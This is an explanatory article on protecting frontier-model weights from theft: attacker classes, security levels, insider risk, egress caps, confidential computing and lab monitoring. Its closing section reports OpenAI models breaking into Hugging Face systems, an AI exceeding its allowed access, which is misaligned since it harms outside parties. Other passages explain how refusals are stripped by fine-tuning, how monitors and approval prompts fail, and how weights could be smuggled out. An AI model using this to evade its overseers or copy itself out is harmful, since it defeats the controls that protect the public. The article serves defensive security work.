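# Security jobs at frontier AI labs: protecting model weights, and whether this work is an exception in the debate over joining a lab

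## Model weights and the argument about working at AI labs

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train some of the most capable AI models. The most valuable things their security staff guard are the files that hold the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model.

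Many people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether they should work at AI labs. Some who would refuse most lab jobs make an exception for security jobs, but others don't. Much of the disagreement is about what a thief could do with a copy of the model weights.

### What the weights are

A language model uses arithmetic to guess what text comes next. It turns a piece of text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result into a guess. The weights are also numbers, and they start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. The training software measures how wrong each guess was, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text (rumoured to be more than ten terabytes for OpenAI's GPT-4). Everything the trained model can do, from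 translating to writing code, depends on the resulting weights.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model. K3 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone may download it and run it on their own machines (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The weights would fit on a pocket-sized two-terabyte drive, and copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection would take about three and a half hours.

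### What they cost to make and to copy

RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost of a training run, which has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4.

Even those sums leave out most of the cost, because a lab runs many experiments before a final training run and trains some models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according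 to Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That figure covers the whole company, so it is an upper limit on what Anthropic spent on its models and doesn't show what any one of them cost.

Stealing the weights saves a thief at least the cost of the final training run, but probably not the whole research budget. A rival can learn a good deal about what works from publications, rumour and the behaviour of released models, and Denain and Wu point out that such a rival might match the leaders' results for a fraction of the original cost without stealing anything. A thief also gets only part of the know-how for building the stolen model's successor.

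Running a stolen copy is cheap. RAND put the cost of computing a model's answers at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that price, the $78 million cost of training GPT-4 would have paid for about 12 trillion words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together, but might be able to work that out from the structure of the weights. The release of Kimi K3's weights suggests that a competent company can get such a model running without much difficulty. Willison noted that one marketplace was already listing seven providers of K3 when the weights came out, most of them charging the same price as Moonshot. A thief would get less help, since Moonshot intended others to run K3.

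Someone who steals a model's weights has the product, which is not true of most trade secrets. A thief with the design of a jet engine or an advanced chip still needs the factory, the suppliers and years of practice to make it.

### Why someone would steal them

Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre that produced the report, set out the case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Nevo describes the weights as the result of everything expensive about AI: the computing power, the data, and the lab's many improvements in method. Someone who steals the weights gets the finished model without paying for any of these.

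A thief can also bypass the lab's safeguards. Labs normally sell access to a model through an interface that sends customers' requests to the lab's computers and returns the answers. The lab can watch for someone asking for help with a weapon and cut them off. It also trains the model to refuse such requests. But a thief can run the model on private machines, where the lab can't monitor its use, and can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, a further round of training that changes the weights. Nevo says that once someone has the weights, there is "almost nothing to stop" them from abusing the model.

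In 2023, the weights of Meta's Llama model leaked onto the internet. The security failure was minor, since Meta was giving the weights to nearly anyone who asked and planned to release them anyway. But Nevo considers the leak an interesting experiment because it showed people that guardrails added by fine-tuning, such as refusals, are unreliable. Open-weight models have the same weakness, which has led to warnings such as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

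Some people would use a model for harm if they could. Within a month of GPT-4's launch, someone had built ChaosGPT, a program that used the model to pursue the goal of destroying humanity. It got nowhere, and Nevo doesn't present it as a threat in itself. The worry is that someone with the same aim could get hold of a model that can help design a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and that no lab could switch it off.

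A lab will soon have a better model than the one stolen from it. Nevo grants that this reduces the harm of the theft somewhat if the concern is economic competition between countries, though even then the theft might put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. It reduces the harm much less if the concern is misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its successor comes out, and the lab cannot recall the copy.

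Labs have other secrets, including their source code, training data and research ideas, and Nevo thinks these deserve protection too. RAND concentrated on the weights partly because they are easier to guard. Many of the staff need to know a model's architecture and an engineer can memorise it, but nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. Few jobs require free access to the full set, and a lab has a chance of noticing or blocking a transfer that large. However, a lab with a product to sell can't simply keep the weights offline, because customers expect answers at all hours.

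Guarding the files also does not prevent distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities without taking the weights. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that AI companies based in China are doing this to American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

### Capability work, safety research and security work

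Capability work is work that mainly makes AI models better at tasks. For example, an engineer might spend a day comparing two small training runs to see whether a different mix of data would let the next large model learn more from the same amount of computing.

Safety research is meant to keep AI models from causing catastrophic harm. It includes alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their makers intend. For example, a researcher might train a small model to deceive its users in one narrow way, then test whether a proposed detection method catches the deception. The essay *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, lists such work alongside tests for dangerous abilities and methods for supervising models that outperform their supervisors.

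Security work keeps outsiders, insiders and software from taking or tampering with a lab's models and secrets. A security engineer might review the accounts that can read the stored weights, find that a script from a finished project still has access, and revoke that access. Anthropic's job advertisement *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* describes a team that decides how people and programs prove their identity to the training computers, and designs the cryptography that protects the weights. Much of this would be familiar to someone who had secured a bank's systems. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI security* says that the methods and mindset still resemble those of conventional information security, although the speed of AI progress and the technology's peculiarities call for new techniques.

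### The objection to joining a lab, and the reply

The basic objection to working at a lab is that the labs are trying to build very powerful general AI, nobody yet knows how to make it safe, and most jobs at a lab bring it closer. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) applies this to the "overwhelming majority" of roles, not just the engineers who train the models. Salespeople, recruiters and fundraisers make the company more successful, which helps it build more powerful models sooner. Bringing forward the arrival of very powerful AI is usually called acceleration, and it leaves less time to prepare.

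In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, Joe Rogero (2025) always answers no when engineers ask whether to join a lab, and gives safety researchers the same answer. Rogero thinks most of the labs' safety work enables or excuses building larger models and leaves the hard problems of alignment untouched. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It counts as an alignment technique, but it was also a breakthrough for companies selling chatbots. Rogero's arguments concern research, whistleblowing and attempts to influence a lab's decisions from within, and don't mention security staff. However, the closing advice is to avoid any organisation explicitly trying to build general AI, whatever one's skills, which would cover security staff too.

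The basic reply is that acceleration is bad, but a job that speeds AI up a little may still reduce the danger overall. 80,000 Hours discusses the same technique as Rogero and concedes that the technique has arguably sped up the whole field. It still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance, though it admits that people disagree sharply about which research does. It adds that some jobs could even slow AI progress down. Some people reject weighing harms against benefits in this way, and hold that no contribution to acceleration is acceptable until someone has a plan for making AI safe.

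Security work looks like a promising candidate for the reply. Research on controlling models may well improve the next product, but revoking an old script's access doesn't make any model more capable. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial regardless of how responsible the company is, and explicitly says it would not make the same guess about a communications job. Does a job that only keeps weights from being stolen escape the objection?

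A little notation helps to show what the answer depends on. Let Δp be the amount by which one more security employee lowers the chance of a theft, H the harm that the theft would do, and A the harm from any acceleration that the job causes. The job reduces risk on balance if

Δp × H > A

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft would do 1,000 units of harm and that one extra employee makes it a tenth of a percentage point less likely. The employee then prevents one unit of expected harm, which is less than the harm from acceleration if that is two units. If the employee instead made the theft a full percentage point less likely, the job would prevent ten units, far more than the two it causes. The inequality leaves out what the person might have achieved in another job, which matters a great deal to anyone choosing between offers but doesn't affect whether this job does more harm than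 good.

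## Who tries to steal model weights, and the five security levels

How much one more security employee lowers the chance of theft depends on who is trying to steal the weights. Measures that keep out a hobbyist may barely slow down a foreign intelligence service. People in AI security still use the terms from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts attackers into five classes and defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A lab at a given level should be able to stop attackers in the class with the same number.

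When the report came out in 2024, labs had begun to publish frontier safety policies, which require stronger safeguards for more capable models. These policies often named the kinds of thieves a model needed protection from, but had no concrete plans for stopping them. RAND offered its security levels as a rough blueprint.

### The attackers and the levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), each defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Attackers in each class can do everything that attackers in lower classes can.

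| Level | Whom it should stop | Size of one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals after an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Freelance hackers, or skilled groups making a low-priority attempt |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
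| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources built up over decades | The handful of operations that such a state cares about most |

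States routinely run operations like those in the fourth row. RAND estimates that the leading countries can each carry out more than 100 a year, and cites a press report that American spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011. A former FBI director implied that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. These figures cover every kind of target, so they show what states could do to an AI lab but don't measure how often they try.

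States have advantages over criminals besides money. A state can tap communications networks and shield its hackers from the law. It can also collect zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. RAND notes that Chinese law requires people who discover such a flaw to report it to the state before they tell the company that could fix it. A lab with several layers of defence has a good chance of stopping an intruder who has two zero-days, but an intruder with fifty may be able to break each layer in turn, including the software that detects intruders.

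RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, though not exactly the same measures. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but already has a badge and a login. Because insiders are grouped with syndicates, a lab can reach SL2 without any programme aimed at its own staff, even though insiders are one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level.

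The definitions offer weaker assurances at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the strongest states. In 2024 nobody could build an SL5 system. RAND judged that no lab could protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers, and that developing and installing the missing defences might take about five years. RAND did not say which models need which level. That depends on what a model can do and whether a thief could get similar abilities elsewhere.

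### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND's report groups 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, into nine categories. RAND included a method if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts said it had been used in attacks that were still secret. Most of the examples come from outside AI.

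Several categories cover ordinary computer break-ins. Attackers can run their own code on the victim's machines, usually by exploiting a flaw in the software, as the WannaCry ransomware did on 200,000 computers in 150 countries. They can also log in with someone else's credentials. In 2012 hackers accessed Dropbox users' credentials with an employee's reused password, which had leaked from LinkedIn.

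A more ambitious attacker can undermine the system that decides who gets access. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a company that sold encryption devices, and weakened the devices' encryption. An attacker can also bypass that system. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped a USB stick in the street containing unencrypted details of security patrols and of plans for protecting the Queen. The equivalent at an AI lab might be a forgotten copy of the weights left over from training.

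Some attacks work only on AI systems. They exploit the software that labs use to build and run models, or the answers that a model gives. Researchers have recovered part of the weights of several OpenAI models using only the access that any customer has. RAND found that experts disagreed on whether someone could extract a whole model this way, with some thinking it very easy and others obviously infeasible. Distillation is another attack that works only on AI systems.

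The remaining categories owe more to traditional spying and burglary:

- Attackers can listen in on a system or reach one that has no internet connection. The CIA once picked up the sounds of an Egyptian cipher machine through microphones in an office below the embassy.
- They can get to the equipment itself. A $180 USB cable, once someone plugs it in, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. At the far end of this category are armed break-ins and military takeover.
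- They can come in through a supplier. Thieves reached the customer data of the American retailer Target through the company that looked after its heating and air conditioning.
- They can work on people, for example by bribing an employee, blackmailing one, or getting a spy hired.

A lab with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer, because strong defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another. The value of a new security employee therefore depends partly on whether they work on the route a thief would take.

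### How RAND estimated what attackers can do

RAND asked experts how likely an operation of each class would be to succeed with each method, and summarised the answers as scores from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 percent. These are some of the scores:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
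| Tricking staff into helping (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Working out the weights from a model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The scores helped determine what each security level requires. RAND first placed the defences against each attack method at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Getting a spy hired scores 1 for a crime syndicate and 3 for a standard state operation, so defences aimed specifically at planted spies would start at SL4. Experts then adjusted the lists of defences over several rounds.

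Each score is the chance that a method gets the attacker a useful step closer to the weights, not the chance of stealing them. A real theft usually takes several steps. An attacker who needs four, with an independent 80 percent chance at each and no second tries, will succeed only about 41 percent of the time. But a lab may face many attackers. If ten try independently and each has only a 20 percent chance of stealing the weights, at least one will succeed about 89 percent of the time. The scores also assume that the target is an average technology company with SL1 security, so the methods would be less likely to work against a lab with better defences.

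All of this rests heavily on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, of whom 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies. The rest came from government, the security industry, independent AI work and the study of insider threats. They gave first estimates, commented on a draft of the combined scores, and argued about them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave remarks or ranges instead of numbers, so the published scores are what the report calls a "conceptual 'center of mass'" of opinion rather than true averages. RAND disregarded an expert's claim that a method was infeasible for a class of attacker if such attackers were known to have used it.

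The experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical intrusion, supply chains, spies and what states can do. Their views ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would stop everyone to thinking that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the optimists are right, a lab with good staff could stop every thief using measures that already exist. If the pessimists are right, extra staff would do almost nothing against the strongest states, though they could still stop everyone else.

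Part of the disagreement seems to come from people's backgrounds. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report that applies the same attacker classes to the theft of training methods, drew on consultations with 20 experts. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing, were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. The intelligence veterans may know more, since many of the national security experts interviewed for the 2024 report said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

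### Known leaks and thefts

By mid-2024, RAND knew of one clear case and one debatable case of a frontier model leaking irreversibly. It cited the leaks of Meta's Llama in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

Meta's model weights leaked, but Meta had already been sharing them with outside researchers whose applications it approved. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* recounts that Meta made the weights of the next version, Llama 2, widely available that July. The French AI company Mistral also had a model itself leak. Its chief executive confirmed the leak, and press coverage described the model as nearing GPT-4's performance. RAND presumably hedged its count because a model that nearly matches the best is only arguably one of the best.

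The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is a clearer case of theft, but Ding did not take weights. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he stole information about the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models. It included chip blueprints meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

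Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying files in 2022, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He also founded his own company and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

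In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The trade-secret convictions stood, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on his company and on four entities tied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in startups.

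The judge found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This is hardly reassuring about Google's defences at the time, because an employee with no evident training as a spy copied secrets for almost a year and still had them when he left. But a couple of thousand pages of documents are far less data than a terabyte of weights, which the same employee might have found much harder to move unnoticed.

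None of these three cases involved a spy or a criminal gang breaking into a lab to copy a model it meant to keep private. That is only weak evidence that such thefts don't happen. RAND's count ends in mid-2024 and includes only cases that had become public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a lab might not notice the theft, and a lab that did notice might keep quiet. RAND adds that most sophisticated, persistent hacking groups of the kind states run go undiscovered for years.

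### What the levels leave out

A lab could reach SL5 for its weights and still lose the knowledge of how to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address this with a separate set of five levels for what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These insights are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. Someone who steals a training method, unlike someone who steals weights, has to supply the chips, data and engineers, but can reuse the method for every later model.

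Methods are also much harder to guard. Some of the most valuable can be explained in a short conversation, and researchers carry them in their heads as well as on their laptops. The new report lists 44 ways to steal them, including getting an employee to reveal them in casual conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated several attacks as feasible even for amateurs, because they depend on the victim's carelessness rather than the attacker's skill. At the highest level, the protections could include on-site living quarters and travel bans, which few researchers would welcome. A lab may reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. Neither scale covers chip designs, which were among the things Ding took.

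The 2024 levels also concern only theft and copying. A limit on how much data can leave the building would not stop someone from tampering with a model in place. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* warns that altered or "poisoned" weights can make a model's output wrong or even dangerous. An attacker could also corrupt the data on which a lab trains its next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say poisoned data could make a model leak its developer's secrets when something triggers it. Many of the defences against theft would also help against tampering, since an attacker who can't reach the weights can't change them, but a lab's security level doesn't directly measure how well it would detect a change.

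The levels also mostly assume a foreign thief. RAND warns that a lab will find it significantly harder to protect its weights if its own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home. A government can send police to a data centre or pass a law that entitles it to a copy, and a security team can do little to stop either.

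## What a lab's security staff do to protect the weights

Almost everything the public knows about labs' defences comes from the labs, which hold back details that would help a thief. Anthropic's accounts are among the fullest. In May 2025 it adopted the ASL-3 Security Standard, a tier of its frontier safety policy meant to protect weights from most attackers, though not from a state that singles the company out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 controls Anthropic added to meet the standard. At the time, 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or closely related work. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten of the controls that protect its weights.

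The labs say much less about stopping the strongest states from stealing weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft plan for this on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with the labs' own security engineers.

Most controls slow researchers down a little, and people work around those that slow them too much. Much of a security engineer's job is deciding how much inconvenience each protection is worth.

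### Fewer copies and narrower access

Labs make many copies of the weights, and each one has to be guarded. Training software saves the weights at intervals so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work, and researchers make altered versions to experiment on. Thiergart (2025), one of the Task Force's leaders, said in the talk *Security* that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops in May 2025. Anyone who stole or hacked such a laptop could get the weights without breaking into the data centre. Thiergart expected labs to remove these copies from the laptops.

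Anthropic configures its cloud storage so that nobody can write weights to a location outside the area its security team controls. The drawback is that researchers can't copy a model to whichever machine is available. This control is weakest where the lab itself needs copies elsewhere, since a popular model has to run on many machines at once, some of which belong to cloud companies. Anthropic requires equivalent controls from partners that run its models, but it depends on the partners' staff to apply them.

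The next step is to cut the number of people and programs that can open each copy. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, an internal service staff use to request access to resources. Permission for anything sensitive expires after a set time unless someone renews it, so an engineer who moves to another project doesn't keep the old project's access for years. Staff who can't find the exact permission they need tend to ask for one that is too broad, so OpenAI had GPT-4 suggest narrower ones, with people checking the suggestions.

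Other controls make a stolen login less useful. Anthropic's staff log in with a physical security key that works only on the real site, so an attacker who tricks an engineer into using a fake login page gains nothing. If the attacker steals a login another way, the systems that hold the weights still reject any device the company hasn't approved, and reject sensitive requests from outside approved networks. Staff with special privileges must log in again every hour. Anthropic also separates its networks, so that someone who breaks into a less sensitive part can't easily reach the weights from there.

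These logins and requests are a small nuisance. They mostly fail to stop an attacker who has taken over the engineer's laptop while the engineer is logged in, because that attacker has the right device, the right network and up to an hour to use them.

Controls also fail wherever someone has made an exception. Research needs unusual set-ups at short notice, and OpenAI says it is sometimes vital to allow exceptions, with other safeguards to compensate. When Anthropic listed the work it still had to do in 2025, the first item was resolving and reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. This work is dull, and a lab short of security staff will probably leave it until last.

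### Approval by two people

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical key, write down a reason, and get a second person to approve the request in real time. The permission expires automatically. OpenAI requires several approvals before anyone can reach the storage that holds sensitive weights or change the code that sets up its research computers.

This control stops a thief who has bribed one engineer or stolen one account. It also causes some delays for researchers, which are worst when an experiment breaks at night and everyone who can approve a repair is asleep.

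Two people can conspire, but the second person is more likely to approve a request out of habit. Anthropic has seen this happen with its coding agent, Claude Code, which its engineers use and which usually asks permission before running an unfamiliar command. Anthropic found these checks weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because nearly every command is harmless and people stop paying attention. Most of the agent's users also let it change code without asking. Someone approving a colleague's request for the weights is presumably more careful, but a person who has approved two hundred honest requests may not read the next one closely. Keeping such requests rare helps, which is another reason to let fewer people make them.

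Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections, which include approval by two people, cover unsophisticated insiders but not sophisticated ones. It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access, not skill. So Anthropic does not claim it can stop a researcher who works with the weights every day, who would be the most obvious person for a foreign government to approach.

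### Allow-lists for software

An allow-list lets a computer run only approved programs, whereas ordinary antivirus software blocks programs it recognises as bad. If an Anthropic employee opens an infected attachment, the program inside it shouldn't start, even if it is completely new.

This control affects researchers more than most staff because they constantly try new tools and must now get each one approved. Anthropic claims only that the list, together with its detection software, blocks less sophisticated malware. A skilled attacker can exploit a flaw in a program already on the list. Some approved programs, such as the interpreter for the Python programming language, also run scripts that the list may not cover.

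An attacker can also corrupt an approved program before it reaches the lab. Modern software includes hundreds of components written by outsiders, and if a thief adds a few lines to one of them, the lab installs those lines along with the rest. Anthropic scans the components it uses and verifies packages before installing them. For its own most sensitive code, it requires extra reviews of some changes and a cryptographic signature that shows who made each change. It also runs automatic tests that catch some mistakes, such as a connection between two machines that should not be able to exchange data.

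Reviewing code takes engineers' time. Anthropic uses its Claude models to help with routine reviews and says the measures do not significantly slow its engineers down, but it gives no figures.

### Limits on what can leave

A thief who has opened a copy of the weights still has to get it out, so labs restrict where data can go and how much can leave.

OpenAI's research computers can send data only to internet addresses on an approved list, so malicious software on them can't connect to its owner's server. A rule like this on Google's laptops might have stopped Linwei Ding's uploads. Researchers have to wait whenever they need data from a site that isn't on the list. The rule fails if the list includes a site where anyone can open an account and upload files, so OpenAI tries to keep the list short.

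An egress limit caps the amount of data that can leave a system, whatever its destination. Because the weights are so large, the cap is meant to make them harder to steal. Anthropic regards most of its other measures as standard practice but calls this one experimental.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a model has a trillion weights and that each takes up one byte, so that the full set is one terabyte. The time needed to send it out depends on the rate at which data can leave:

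| Rate at which data can leave | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second | 2.2 hours |
| 40 megabytes per second | 6.9 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years |

If outbound traffic is capped at a gigabit per second, a thief could copy the weights in an afternoon. At one megabyte per second, the thief would have to go unnoticed for more than eleven days. The cap doesn't stop the theft by itself, but it gives the security team time to spot the traffic and cut it off, provided someone is monitoring it.

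Now suppose the public uses this model, and it sends out 10 million tokens a second at about four bytes each. That is 40 megabytes per second, or a terabyte of ordinary answers about every seven hours. The lab can't set its cap on total traffic any lower without cutting off customers, and a thief who could use the whole allowance would have the weights in seven hours. A cap on total traffic alone cannot protect a popular model. Even a thief who took only 1 percent of the allowance, to go unnoticed amid the daily changes in demand, could finish in 29 days.

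A lab with customers has to separate the model's answers from all other data leaving the same machines. It can send the answers along their own path and put a far lower cap on everything else. It then has to check that the path carries only answers, since a thief inside could disguise pieces of the weights as text and send them to an ordinary-looking customer account. Thiergart and colleagues recommend monitoring for hidden data and unusual traffic patterns, but as a supplement to the cap, because a clever thief may evade the monitoring.

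The thief can also shrink the files. Kimi K3's published files take up a little over half a byte per weight. Storing the trillion weights at that size would cut every time in the table by more than 40 percent.

In 2025, Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. In February 2026, it still said only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect. Before it could set any limit, the security team had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems, and Anthropic says this improved its ability to detect intruders.

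A tight egress cap most hinders research that moves a lot of data. Someone studying a model's internal workings may record far more data than the model's answers contain, and has to analyse it inside the protected area. The cap also doesn't protect training methods, because a description of them is short enough to fit under it. But egress limits and many of the other controls here would also hinder a model that tried to copy its own weights out.

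### Confidential computing

Labs encrypt stored weights, so a thief who takes the file without the key can't read it. But as OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out, someone has to decrypt the weights and load them onto a computer to use them. A hacker who controls that computer, or a dishonest administrator at the cloud company that owns it, could then copy them from memory.

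Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside the AI chip, and the rest of the machine can't read the part of memory that holds them. Before the lab's systems release the key, the chip has to prove its identity and what software it is running, using a secret that the manufacturer built into it. Even an administrator with full control of the machine should see only encrypted data.

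The chips available so far fall short of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the machine's main processor, so an attacker who breaks that processor's defences may also get past the memory protection. Chip makers' security claims also exclude physical attacks, such as opening the case and tapping the wires.

An attacker may also be able to steal the weights using only operations that the chip is supposed to allow. Running a model normally involves copying blocks of numbers and sending results back to the main processor. Someone who controls the order of operations could copy the weights into the place where results go and then send them out. Current chips have no defence against this. Thiergart and colleagues consider two approaches promising. The chip could check that operations happen in an approved order,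 as a research design called Ascend-CC does. Or the lab could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of those can leak anything, alone or in combination. The second approach needs no help from the chip maker but makes more work for the lab's engineers.

The most secure version of this slows researchers down because it runs only code that someone has checked and signed. A researcher who wants to test a one-line change has to wait for someone to check and sign it.

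### Vetting and watching insiders

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company screens employees and contractors, trains them regularly, and monitors its systems for unusual activity. Anthropic collects security records from across the company and uses software to search them for suspicious patterns. It also plants decoys, such as tempting files or accounts that nobody has an honest reason to use, to expose anyone who accesses them.

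Screening can catch someone with a criminal record or a false CV, but not someone who is honest when hired and is bribed or threatened three years later. Monitoring can miss an insider's theft because the theft can look very much like normal work. Ding, for example, copied files for nearly a year. Decoys help to some extent, but not against an insider who knows exactly where the real weights are and never searches for them.

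There is also far more activity to watch than people can read. Anthropic has one of its models check at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produces for more than 90 percent of its staff. The model raises about 10,000 flags a week. Other models discard common false alarms and summarise the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 of the full records. In one test the checking model caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks, but Anthropic did not test the filter that discards flags. This system watches an AI agent, but a team watching people also has more activity than it can read, and people object to being watched.

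They have some reason to. Close monitoring means that an employer watches what its staff do all day, and strict vetting asks about their finances, families and foreign friends. Vetting is a particular problem for AI labs because so many of their technical staff are not American. Thiergart thinks that official US security clearances are too slow for the industry, and that labs need a new way to clear foreigners who want to work for them. Governments also protect secrets by telling each person only what they need to know. Thiergart expects that doing this at a lab would reduce productivity by a prohibitive amount.

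### Buildings, suppliers and outside testers

A visitor to a lab's office might steal a laptop or leave a microphone behind. Anthropic uses several layers of office security, supervises guests, destroys old storage devices securely, and buys hardware only from vendors it has vetted. OpenAI says that access controls and inspections protect the buildings where its models run. These measures don't inconvenience researchers much. The main weakness is that a lab can check its direct suppliers fairly well but knows less about those suppliers' own suppliers. Someone who alters a chip at the factory could add a way to bypass every protection the chip is supposed to provide.

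Labs also pay outsiders to attack their systems. These red teams look for forgotten accounts or badly configured servers that the lab's own staff no longer notice. Outside auditors examined Anthropic's first design for its ASL-3 controls and made suggestions that the company calls important. OpenAI has hired a security consultancy to attack its research computers and also has its own red team.

Testing puts little burden on researchers, but a clean result proves less than it may seem to. A hired team has only weeks, while a state has years and can blackmail an engineer or threaten someone's parents. The labs also publish very little about the results. OpenAI, for example, didn't name the consultancy or disclose any of its findings. Outsiders can therefore see that a lab takes testing seriously, but not whether it passed.

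### What a sudden tightening cost OpenAI

The labs' own documents are usually vague about the drawbacks of security. OpenAI was more specific in August 2026, after its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was also preparing a new model, Astra, and said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra could attack well-defended computer systems without human help. It promised stronger encryption and other protections for the weights, tighter limits on networks and tools, and more monitoring. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.

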